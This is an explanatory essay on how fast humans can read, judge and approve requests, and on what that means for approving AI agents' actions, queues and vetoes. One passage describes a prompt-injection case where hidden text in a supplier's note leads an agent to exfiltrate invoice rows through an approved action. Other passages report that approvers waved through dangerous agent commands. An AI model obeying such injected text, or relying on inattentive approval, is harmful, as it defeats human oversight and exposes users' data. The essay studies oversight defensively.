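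In the lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a real word. *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* lists two experiments of this kind in which brain activity related to recognising words appeared at about 148 and 170 ms. If the earliest reliable button presses came about 110 ms after these brain signals, as they did when people recognised animals, they would come at 260 to 280 ms, and the average press would be later. A person who has recognised the word "delete" still doesn't know what would be deleted.

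### Checking a memorised list

Approvers have to check some requests against something they remember, such as a short list of blocked accounts. *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) measured how long a very simple check of this kind takes.

Eight students each saw between one and six digits, one at a time. Two seconds after the last one, a warning signal came on, followed by a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. Their average time fitted a straight line almost perfectly:

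RT = 397 ms + 38 ms × number of digits in the list.

Responses therefore took about 435 ms for a one-digit list and about 625 ms for a six-digit list. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list for a whole part of the session. Each extra digit again added 38 ms, even after an average of 120 trials with the list.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits per second. He also argued that they go through the whole list even if they find a match early, because for lists of two to six digits, each extra digit added nearly the same time to "yes" and "no" answers. If people stopped at the match, they would check about half the list on average before answering "yes", so each extra digit would add half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers.

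People might instead compare all the digits at once and answer when the slowest comparison finishes. Sternberg calculated the most that extra digits could slow people down in that case, and the measured slowdown was greater. His calculation assumes that the comparisons don't affect one another, so people could still be making them all at once if the comparisons share a limited capacity. Either way, each extra digit adds about 40 ms to the response time.

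Checking a digit against a short list, where a match is obvious, is the simplest check an approver could make. A rule such as "no large payments to new suppliers" requires the approver to work out what counts as large and which suppliers are new.

### The keystroke-level model

Computer users often pause before the next step, even when they know the task well. Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, included these pauses in a method for predicting how long an expert takes to do a given task on a given system. A designer lists the actions the task requires and adds up their standard times.

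DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*, adapted from a book by the interface designer Jef Raskin, gives these times:

| Action | Standard time |
|---|---|
| Press a key or mouse button | 0.2 s |
| Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| Move the hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| Prepare mentally for the next step | 1.35 s |

The designer also adds any time spent waiting for the computer. Someone who is typing and wants to save a file by clicking an icon takes 3.05 seconds to prepare mentally, move a hand to the mouse, point and click. A shortcut of two key presses takes 1.75 seconds, including the mental preparation.

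Mental preparation takes 1.35 seconds, longer than any other action in the table and about two and a half times the New Zealand volunteers' average choice reaction time. That covers getting ready for a familiar step, but not reading or judging an unfamiliar request, so it doesn't measure how long such a decision takes. The model's standard times come from experiments in which people carried out prescribed tasks, so they already knew what to do. The 1.35 seconds is also an average, so some pauses are shorter.

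According to the Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers, the method is valid only for well-practised, repetitive tasks and leaves out the time people need to learn them. Most of the early tests took place in laboratories. Gray, John and Atwood (1993) tested a related model outside the laboratory on experts doing real work, but that work was also skilled and routine.

### Reading the request

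Here is an invented request of exactly 40 words:

*Please approve a payment of 4,200 pounds to Harlow Print for the March brochures. I attach the invoice. The supplier changed its bank details last week, so the money will go to a new account. Payment is due on Friday.*

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. That is about 250 ms per word, so reading this request once takes about 10 seconds. The reader reaches the most suspicious part, the change of bank details, after about six seconds.

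| Reader | Words per minute | Time for 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 13.7 s |
| Average | 238 | 10.1 s |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 8.0 s |
| Students reading as fast as they could follow a story | 493 | 4.9 s |

The last row comes from an experiment that Edmund Huey published in 1901, in which 20 university students read an easy novel. Brysbaert found no sign that people read short texts faster than long ones, though results from short tests varied more. The average should therefore be a fair guide for a request of this length.

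#### Reading and judging together

Brysbaert combined studies in which people read for understanding or for fun, and left out tests that required them to find errors. He does describe three of those tests, which are closer to an approval than ordinary reading is. Students read short paragraphs in which one word near the end spoiled the sense, and they had to find and mark that word. In one paragraph, someone goes to buy shoes and comes home having forgotten to visit the flower shop to get them.

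| Test | Length of paragraph | Time per paragraph | Equivalent for 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman-Cook | 30 words | 5.8 s | 7.8 s |
| Michigan | 30 words | 8.5 s | 11.3 s |
| Minnesota, students in 1928 | about 52 words | 20 s | 15.6 s |
| Minnesota, students in 1978 | about 52 words | 24 s | 18.5 s |

The Chapman-Cook paragraphs were easy enough for a child of about twelve, while the other two tests used college-level text. Students took up to about 2.4 times as long per word on the harder text. The times include marking the wrong word, which lengthens them a little, but that word wasn't always the last one, so students could sometimes skip the end of a paragraph.

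These tests suggest that judging a 40-word request takes 8 to 18 seconds if the problem is a word that plainly doesn't belong. A changed bank account is harder to judge because the sentence still makes sense, and the approver has to know why the change matters.

#### How reading differs from a simple reaction

The New Zealand study found that simple reaction times vary little with education or age. Reading speed depends much more on skill. In one study that Brysbaert cites, university students read 248 words per minute and people from the wider community read 218. For a 40-word request, that is a difference of 1.3 seconds, about the time of six simple reactions. People reading English as a second language are even slower.

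Each extra word in the request adds slightly more reading time than a whole simple reaction takes. Cutting the request from 40 words to 10 would save about 7.5 seconds, more than any redesign could save from the reaction itself. But a shorter request is only an improvement if it still contains what the approver needs to know. Leaving out the new bank account, for example, would make approval faster but more dangerous.

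### What faster reading costs

Reading speed is limited partly by the eyes, which stop on a piece of text for about 200 to 250 ms before jumping to the next. At each stop, a reader sees about seven or eight letters clearly. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by Mark Seidenberg that four stops a second at seven letters each come to 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word takes up six characters, including the space. To go much faster, a reader has to skip some of the text.

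Brysbaert also cites a 2016 review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. Understanding starts to fall at much lower speeds. In 1982 Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at about 80 to 500 words per minute and found that people understood less of each passage the faster it came. The amount they understood per minute was greatest at 300 words per minute, because up to that speed the extra text made up for what they missed.

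An approver shouldn't aim for that speed. It suits someone who wants to pick up as many ideas as possible and doesn't mind missing some, much as hasty choices can produce the most correct answers per minute. In the payment request, missing one sentence could send 4,200 pounds to a thief.

In two studies from the 1970s, Rayner and George McConkie found that people read faster for a reward without understanding much less. But their participants normally read at 190 to 265 words per minute, so they could speed up before reaching the speeds at which reading Carver's passages became inefficient.

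Showing words one at a time in the same place removes the need for eye movements. Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed reading speed with comprehension under these conditions at no more than 800 words per minute. At that rate, 40 words take 3 seconds. This is the closest figure to a strict minimum for reading the whole request, but it comes from laboratory conditions, and someone reading this way can't look back at the amount or the supplier's name.

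### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in, think about and act on information at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. If a single speed limit did apply to all human thought, it would be unnecessary to time each task separately.

The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes what a typist writes, but pressing the same key harder does not.

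An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Zheng and Meister count each character as 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. That gives 10 bits per second. But in a study of 168,000 volunteers that Zimmer (2024) describes in The New York Times, the average was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

Finger speed might be what limits typists, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

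| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising 1s and 0s for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in experiments like Hick's | about 5 |
| Typing | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

The figures span a factor of ten, and several of the high ones look too high. In the study of drawings, people saw 16 objects for half a second and most could name two. Zheng and Meister treat each name as a choice among 1,000 nouns, or 10 bits, and divide the 20 bits by half a second. But people could keep working on what they had seen after the drawings vanished, so half a second is too short. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that their speaking figure leaves out much of the predictability of language. Their reading figure is based on the assumption that readers take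 in seven to nine new letters each time their eyes stop. Brysbaert's 238 words per minute, at five letters a word, gives about 20 bits per second instead.

At least one of the errors makes people look too slow. Zheng and Meister report about 7 bits per second for the video game Tetris, based on 36 possible placements per piece and three to four pieces a second, but those figures work out to 16 to 21 bits per second.

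Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are probably reliable to within a factor of two. That is precise enough for their main argument, that the senses gather about 100 million times more information than people use, but not for telling whether an approval takes 5 seconds or 10.

#### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not work on the estimate, told Zimmer that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a far higher rate. He agreed with the estimate for conscious tasks, the kind that matter for approvals.

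Others object that people see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance, which would need far more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister reply that this is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the point where a person is looking, and people fill in the rest by moving their eyes. They also doubt photographic memory. A 1970 report described a person who seemed to memorise dot patterns at about 100 bits per second, but no later study has supported it.

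A more basic objection to all such measures is that information theory, as *Information Theory and Cognition* notes, deals with whole sets of possible messages, whereas a person thinks about one particular message. A request can be worded in quite predictable English and still take a long time to judge.

#### Applying it to a request

Approving or refusing a request conveys at most 1 bit, which would take a tenth of a second at 10 bits per second. Nobody can press a button that fast even in response to a light, so the rate has to apply to what the approver takes in as well as to the answer.

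The 40-word request contains about 200 letters, so by the typist's rule it carries roughly 200 bits. At 10 bits per second, reading it would take 20 seconds, twice as long as people actually take. Measured reading speeds therefore give a better estimate of the minimum for ordinary prose.

The figure of 10 bits per second is more useful for material that people can't predict. Typists slow down sharply when copying random characters, and account numbers are close to random. Each digit carries 3.3 bits, so a 16-digit number carries 53 bits and would take about 5 seconds at that rate. Checking the supplier's new account number digit by digit might take an approver about half as long as reading the whole request.

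## What is the shortest time a human approval can take?

An approval takes at least a quarter of a second when the request is one of two familiar signals, and about ten seconds when it is a 40-word paragraph. Understanding the request accounts for nearly all of the difference. The table totals the time to approve the invented payment to Harlow Print, for someone who reads at average speed and answers with a mouse.

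| Part of the step | Time |
|---|---|
| The screen shows the request | 0.01 s |
| The person notices it | 0.1 s |
| The person reads 40 words | 10.1 s |
| The person chooses between two answers | 0.1 s |
| The pointer reaches the button | 1.1 s |
| The finger presses the button | 0.2 s |
| The computer registers the press | 0.01 s |
| Total | 11.6 s |

Woods and colleagues measured the delays at both ends and estimated the time to notice a signal. The time to choose is the increase that Hick's formula gives when the number of lamps goes from one to two. The times for pointing and pressing come from the keystroke-level model. All the steps except reading and pointing take less than half a second in total.

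Some of these parts can overlap, since people can move the pointer while they read and may decide before the last word. If the pointer is already on the correct button, the total falls to about 10.5 seconds, so the reading time alone is a reasonable lower limit.

Refusing can be quicker than approving. The reader of this request reaches the change of bank details after about six seconds and can refuse immediately. Approving it responsibly means reading to the end, because the last sentence might contain a problem.

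Distance adds little to the time it takes to read and approve a paragraph, though it matters when someone is only reacting to a lamp. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the round trip to an approver 5,000 km away takes at least 50 ms.

### Minimum times for different requests

The laboratory results give a range of minimum times, depending on what the person has to understand.

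| What the person does | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a key at any signal | about 200 ms | Average of young adults |
| Answers one of two familiar signals by a known rule | 250–400 ms | Averages of practised people |
| Decides whether a picture shows an animal | about 260 ms | Earliest reliable answers |
| Applies a new rule about colour and letter | about 530 ms | Average of 1,466 adults |
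| Checks a digit against six remembered digits | about 625 ms | Average of eight students |
| Reads 40 words of ordinary prose | about 10 s | Average of adult readers |

The times in the first five rows apply when a finger is already on the right key or lever. Moving a pointer to a button takes about 1.1 seconds, longer than any of those five times.

Reading 40 words takes about 16 times as long as checking a digit against a list. A designer could save that extra time by replacing the paragraph with a green or red light, which a practised person can respond to in under 400 ms. But whoever wrote the rule that sets the colour would then be judging the payment, while the approver only responded to the light.

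### Answers that don't depend on the request

Pressing "approve" whenever a window opens is a simple reaction and takes about 200 ms. Transmitted information, which Hick measured in his hurried subjects, can be used to calculate how much such a press depends on the request.

Suppose one request in ten is bad. An observer who sees only the answers starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether each request is bad. If the approver refuses every bad request and approves every good one, the answers remove all that uncertainty. If the approver presses "approve" every time, the answers transmit zero information about which requests were bad, and a timer that pressed the button after 200 ms would do just as well.

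A person who would give the same answer whatever the request said has not judged the request. Simple reaction time is the lower limit for pressing a button, but approving a request takes longer because it also requires judging the request.

A long run of approvals doesn't prove that nobody is judging, though. A careful approver who receives only good requests also approves every one, and those answers carry no information either. Careful and careless approvers differ only in how they would answer a bad request, so you can tell them apart by sending one.

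Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Claude Code is an AI agent that uses a language model to write and run software. Before it runs a command, it can show a permission prompt, which the developer approves or refuses. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task during which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

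This is good evidence, with some reservations, that many approvals of such prompts involve almost no review. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been careless. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. It reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone could mean that most commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything.

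#### Judging a whole class in advance

A quick approval can still reflect a real judgement if the person has already judged that whole class of requests. For example, a manager who decided last week that payments under 50 pounds to existing suppliers are always fine can approve the next one without reconsidering the question.

The manager still needs longer than a simple reaction, because they have to find the amount and the supplier's name to recognise that this payment belongs to the class. If a program has already sorted the payments so that only small ones to existing suppliers reach the manager, there is nothing left to recognise, and 200 ms is enough. But in that case the rule and the sorting have already determined the answer, and the press only delays the payment.

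Software often doesn't require a button press for each request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that let a user approve a whole plan at once, or choose "always allow" so that they aren't asked about the same kind of request again. The user approves the plan or rule, not the individual requests, so human time per request has no fixed minimum. Ten minutes spent on a rule that covers 1,000 requests is 0.6 seconds per request, far less than it takes to read one.

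So the objection holds only if the person understood what the class contained, which is often doubtful with AI agents. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed tools such as Python to run any script, which is nearly as permissive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file named setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

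A request in an approved class can also be bad because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful judgement of the request's class would not reveal the problem.

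### How long people take over AI agents' requests

Hossain and colleagues also provide the most direct measurements of how long people take to answer such requests. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed, and gave each volunteer one of four displays. The simplest was a short description of the action. Another showed exactly what the agent would do, for example which file it would send and to whom. A third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier actions. The last contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated the combined effect of the action in one sentence.

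Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were bad, so perfect answers would transmit 1 bit each. The last column of the table is calculated from the approval rates.

| Display | Median time | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Information transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.13 bits |
| Exact action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.19 bits |
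| Instructions and full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.24 bits |
| Linked evidence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.30 bits |

Even with the short description, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, enough time to read about 65 words at an average pace. With more evidence, people took longer and gave more informative answers. They decided about five seconds faster with linked evidence than with the log, and approved fewer bad requests. With 20 people per display, though, the drop in approvals could be due to chance.

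These times are probably longer than people take at work. The volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests deserved a refusal. Hossain and colleagues list this even split as a limitation. The volunteers refused 45% of the bad requests even with the short description, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands that appeared once in a session. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people respond to rare signals more slowly and miss them more easily, and constant prompting probably makes that worse.

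Logs from real work would answer this question if they isolated the time a person takes to approve an action, but existing logs don't. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI. For 253,391 Codex actions, it subtracted each action's running time from the time between the agent's call and its result. The remainder includes both any wait for permission and delays inside the software.

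| Time outside the action itself | Codex actions |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.13 s |
| 90th percentile | 0.24 s |
| Average | 1.11 s |
| 99th percentile | 10.0 s |

A median of 0.13 seconds is too short for a human approval, because it is shorter than an average simple reaction and a person would also have to read the command. Roughly nine actions in ten therefore ran without anyone deciding on them at the time, either because they needed no approval or because a rule or program granted it.

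The slowest 1% took 10 seconds or more, about the time one would expect for reading a short request. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain this tail, but they can't separate human approvals from automatic ones. They expect approvals mainly for new commands, yet the 99th percentile is 8.6 seconds for those and 14.9 seconds for a tool that mostly waits for a command already running. This casts some doubt on their explanation, since some of the tail must come from the software.

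Two other studies timed people doing something close to an approval. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what a coding agent had done, taking an average of 99.7 seconds with the agent's ordinary text display and 44.0 seconds with a visual one. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people working alongside a web-browsing agent spent 23.9 seconds stepping in per set task and 13.8 seconds per free-form task. Those times are totals for whole tasks, which could include several decisions or none.

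The elapsed time in a log can also overstate how long a reviewer spent on a request, since someone who answers after an hour may have looked for ten seconds. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, yet they took longer to respond. The paper suggests that they may have had a growing backlog and left routine submissions until later.

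None of these sources gives the distribution of times people take to answer real permission prompts. The controlled study's estimate for a considered answer is 16 to 39 seconds, but we can't tell from the logs how often people give one.

### Queues

A new request has to wait if the approver is still busy with an earlier one. Because people decide on one request at a time, a person who needs 10 seconds for each can handle at most 6 a minute. If requests arrive at random, delays start well below that rate, because some requests arrive close together and the idle time between clusters can't be saved for later.

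The simplest case, which queueing theorists call M/D/1, has random arrivals, a fixed time per request and one server, here the approver. Let *S* be the time per request, λ the average number of arrivals per second and ρ = λ*S* the share of time the approver is busy. A new request waits for the approver to finish the current one and then handle everything else in line.

The approver is busy a fraction ρ of the time, and a request in progress is on average half done, so finishing it takes ρ*S*/2 on average. If *W* is the average wait, about λ*W* requests are in line when a new one arrives, and clearing them takes λ*W* × *S*, or ρ*W*. Therefore *W* = ρ*S*/2 + ρ*W*, which gives

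*W* = ρ*S* / (2(1 − ρ)).

If 5 requests arrive per minute and each takes 10 seconds to review, the approver is busy 5/6 of the time (ρ = 5/6), and the average wait before review is 8.33/0.333, or 25 seconds. Adding the 10 seconds of review, the answer comes an average of 35 seconds after the request.

| Requests per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1 s |
| 3 | 50% | 5 s |
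| 4 | 67% | 10 s |
| 5 | 83% | 25 s |
| 5.5 | 92% | 55 s |
| 5.9 | 98% | 295 s |
| 6 | 100% | no limit |

At exactly 6 requests a minute, the approver could keep up if the requests came evenly, one every 10 seconds. When they come at random, the approver can't make up for time spent waiting for requests, so the line tends to grow for as long as requests keep coming. At 7 a minute, it grows by about one request every minute.

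At 33 seconds per request, as in the controlled study, a person can handle fewer than two requests a minute. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Answering 200 prompts takes 33 minutes of continuous reading at 10 seconds each, and almost two hours at 33 seconds each.

#### More approvers

A second approver who takes requests from the same line doubles the limit to 12 requests a minute. When 5 requests arrive each minute, the average wait falls from 25 seconds to about 1, because the two approvers are rarely busy at the same time. The 1-second figure comes from a standard approximation, which takes half the wait that would occur if decision times varied as randomly as arrivals.

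Requests wait less time when two approvers share one line than when each has their own. If 10 requests arrive a minute and are split evenly between two lines, they wait 25 seconds. In a shared line they wait about 11 seconds, because neither approver sits idle while requests are waiting for the other.

Adding approvers shortens only the time a request waits for someone to be free. Someone still has to read each request for 10 seconds, so even an approver who is free can't answer sooner than that.

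#### Requiring two approvals

If two people must approve every request, both have to read it, so together they can handle 6 requests a minute instead of the 12 they could handle by dividing the work.

When two people must approve a request, the response time depends on whether they review it at the same time or one after the other. If they start together and both take 10 seconds, the answer comes as soon as it would with one approver. If their times vary, the answer comes when the slower one finishes, which takes about 11.1 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds (an invented figure). If the second approver starts only after the first has said yes, a request takes at least 20 seconds. At 5 requests a minute, the average is 45 seconds, including the wait for the first approver. Requests never queue for the second approver, because they arrive at least 10 seconds apart.

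Requiring two approvals would let fewer bad requests through but block more good ones. If the two people judged independently, and as accurately as the volunteers with the linked evidence, both would approve a bad request 6% of the time, compared with 24% for one person. Both would approve a good request 74% of the time, compared with 86% for one person.

Two approvers would probably miss many of the same hard cases, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, when a problem depended on several earlier steps, people with the linked evidence and people with the log each approved 7 of 30 bad requests. People may also read less carefully when they know that someone else will check. Even if their errors were independent, two inattentive approvers would not be much better than one. At the 13.6% refusal rate from the Anthropic test, a dangerous command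 would get past both 75% of the time.

### Lapses and slow answers

All the times so far are averages or the fastest reliable answers. Someone who relies on an approver to answer in time has to consider the slow answers too.

Sleep researchers study lapses of attention with the psychomotor vigilance test. A person watches a display for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a counter starts running, at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Any response slower than 500 ms counts as a lapse. Rested people have few lapses, but they have more towards the end of the test and many more after a night without sleep.

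Lapses are too slow to be part of a person's normal variation. The typical New Zealand volunteer averaged 231 ms with a standard deviation of 40 ms, so a 500 ms response would be more than six standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen on a bell curve. Lapses probably occur when a person stops paying attention to the task altogether, and they can last much longer than half a second.

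Reaction-time studies often exclude people who respond unreliably. Woods and colleagues counted only responses made within a second of the target, and their volunteers responded in time to 97.1% of targets. Many of the remaining 2.9% were presses that came too early, so the share of real lapses was smaller. But the researchers had already excluded 19 people with unexpectedly poor accuracy, who had responded in time to only 65% of targets. An organisation that needs a reliable approver might well end up with someone like them.

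A small share of lapses has a large effect on a queue. For decision times that vary, the formula for the average wait becomes

*W* = λ × (average of *S*²) / (2(1 − ρ)).

Because the times are squared, one very long decision adds more to the average wait than several slightly long ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that approvals normally take 10 seconds, but 2% take 60 seconds because the approver's mind wanders. Those lapses raise the average approval time by only 10%, from 10 seconds to 11, but at 5 requests a minute they raise the average wait from 25 seconds to 85.

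The chance of at least one lapse also grows with the number of requests. If each request has a 2% chance of meeting a lapse, someone who sends 50 has a 64% chance of meeting at least one. An operator who wants nearly every request answered in time therefore has to allow 60 seconds, even though the typical approval takes 10.

People also leave their desks. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median gap before a developer's next message to the agent was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred longer than 13.9 hours. The average gap was 46.7 minutes, more than 30 times the median. These gaps aren't approval times, because they include reading the agent's work, thinking, typing and going home for the night. But an agent that stops for permission while its user is in a meeting will also have to wait until the user returns.

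If a system cancels approval requests that nobody has answered within 12 seconds, adults at the slow end of the normal reading range, who need 13.7 seconds to read 40 words, can't finish reading a 40-word request in time to answer it. The limit then rewards people who answer before they have finished reading.

### Approving and vetoing

An action that needs approval waits until someone says yes, while an action subject to a veto goes ahead unless someone says no within a set period. A lapse in attention therefore delays a good action when approval is required, but lets a bad one through during a veto period.

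Asking people to veto bad requests instead of approving good ones doesn't reduce the time they need. To object to what a request says, they have to read as far as the problem, then decide and press a button. A veto is a go/no-go task in which the person responds to the bad requests instead of the good ones. Objections to rare bad requests will be slower than average, and letting a good request pass still delays the next decision.

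A queue makes a veto much weaker. Suppose a system allows 15 seconds to object, requests arrive at random at an average of 5 a minute, and a person reads them in order, taking 10 seconds each. The person can finish in time only if they start reading within 5 seconds of the request's arrival. In an M/D/1 queue, the chance of that is (1 − ρ) × exp(λ × 5 seconds), or about 25%, where λ is the arrival rate and ρ is the fraction of time the person is busy. Three quarters of the bad requests would go ahead before the person had finished reading them. If each request needed approval instead, the person would take just as long but would stop every bad request they recognised.

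Developers seem to move from approving actions to vetoing them as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when a person can still undo what the agent has done, but it can't replace approval when one command can delete a database.

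#### Stop-signal times

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how quickly people can stop an action. The usual figure is about 200 ms, which may look like the minimum time for a veto. In the task, a person makes a choice, such as pressing a left or right key in response to an arrow. On some trials, usually about a quarter, a tone shortly after the arrow signals them not to press.

When people succeed in stopping, there is no response to time, so researchers have to estimate how long stopping takes. Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed the standard method in 1984. They treated the task as a race between a process that leads to the key press and another that cancels it, and whichever finishes first wins. Suppose a person's median time to press is 450 ms, and they fail to stop half the time when the tone comes 250 ms after the arrow. The cancelling process must then finish at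 about the median time, 450 ms after the arrow, which is about 200 ms after the tone that started it.

The stopping time measured in the stop-signal task doesn't carry over to vetoes, mainly because the person in the task has nothing to judge. They know before the trial begins that the tone always means "stop", and the clock starts when it sounds. A person vetoing a payment has to find the reason for stopping in the request itself, which takes up most of the veto time.

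The stop-signal task also measures how quickly people cancel their own movement by holding still, when the command hasn't yet left the brain or has only just left it. Someone who vetoes a machine's action has to make a movement, then wait for the computer to register it and for the machine to stop. Even for a person who has been told to press "stop" at a tone, the right comparison is a simple reaction time plus the machine's stopping time.

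Stop-signal times apply to an approver who is about to make a mistake. Someone who has started to press "approve" can still stop if they notice that the bank details have changed at least about 200 ms before the button goes down.

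## When does the floor matter for machines that act faster than people?

The effect of a minimum human response time depends on whether the thing being decided can wait. If an AI agent must get permission before deleting a database, the person's reading time delays the work and limits how many requests get through in a minute, but the database is safe until the answer arrives. A share price, however, can keep falling while a trader reads and thinks, before any human answer can arrive.

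Some cases combine the two. A security team may have to approve cutting a server off from the network while an intruder is still inside it. The server stays connected until the team answers, so a longer review gives the intruder more time.

### Crashes that are over in a second

If a car hits a wall at 50 kilometres per hour and its front crumples by 60 cm, it stops in about 86 ms, assuming it slows down evenly. The fastest route from eye to finger is estimated to take about 114 ms, so nobody could set off an airbag by reacting to the crash. A sensor has to trigger the airbag, using a threshold engineers chose before anyone drove the car.

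Most of the measured examples come from stock markets, where programs do nearly all the trading. In a mini flash crash, as usually defined, the price of one share moves in a single direction, up or down, by more than 0.8% over at least ten trades in less than 1.5 seconds. Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017) report in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* that the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 of these events between 2006 and 2011. Johnson's group later reported that the number rises substantially as the duration falls below human response times, and argued that machines must be responsible.

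Johnson's group used 650 ms as a benchmark for human response, based on research into how quickly chess players see that they are in trouble. People can react faster than that, since the New Zealand volunteers chose between two buttons in about 530 ms. A trader watching one share could therefore press a button during a 650 ms crash, but would hardly have time to decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

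Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted the same kind of event in 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 492 of the 2021 events fell on one day in January, during a rush to buy a few popular shares. The definition excludes anything longer than 1.5 seconds, but raising the limit to 2 seconds added only 11% to the count in 2014 and 7% in 2021, which suggests that most such moves finish within 1.5 seconds.

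Later researchers have disputed Johnson's explanation, though not the speed. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of events. Either a program or a person could have sent that order. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes to market rules, especially a type of order that an exchange fills at once without checking for better prices elsewhere.

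Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of other traders' offers. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the largest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. Most events happened just after the market opened or closed, when traders cancel many offers. If the next offer is far from the current price, one ordinary order can move the price a long way, whoever sends it. The researchers lacked the full record of offers, so they don't rule out other causes.

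This evidence weakens the claim that fast programs reacting to one another cause most mini flash crashes. But the crashes are just as hard to stop, because a person has no time to judge a price that collapses in a second, even if a person caused the collapse.

Larger crashes last longer. The dates, price changes and durations in the table come from Levine and colleagues. The table also shows how many words an average adult, reading 238 words per minute, could read during each event.

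| Event | Change | Duration | Reading time in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini flash crash | at least 0.8% | under 1.5 s | up to 6 |
| US shares, April 2013 | gains of over 1% lost and restored | 3 min | about 700 |
| US dollar, March 2015 | over 3% lost and regained | about 7 min | about 1,700 |
| US shares, May 2010 | fell 5%, then rose 6% | 10 min | about 2,400 |
| US Treasury bonds, October 2014 | yield fell and recovered 1.6% | 12 min | about 2,900 |

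A trader can react in any of the last four, but knowing what to do requires some idea of the cause. The twelve minutes of the Treasury bond crash gave traders plenty of time to press a button, but far too little to explain what was happening. Five US authorities investigated and reported nine months later that they could find no single cause. Levine and colleagues proposed one in 2017. They counted 13 mini flash crashes in shares during the three minutes before bond prices moved, compared with an average of 2.5 and a maximum of 5 in the same three minutes of the previous ten weekdays. They acknowledge that this can't prove cause and effect.

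### Intrusions that take hours or days

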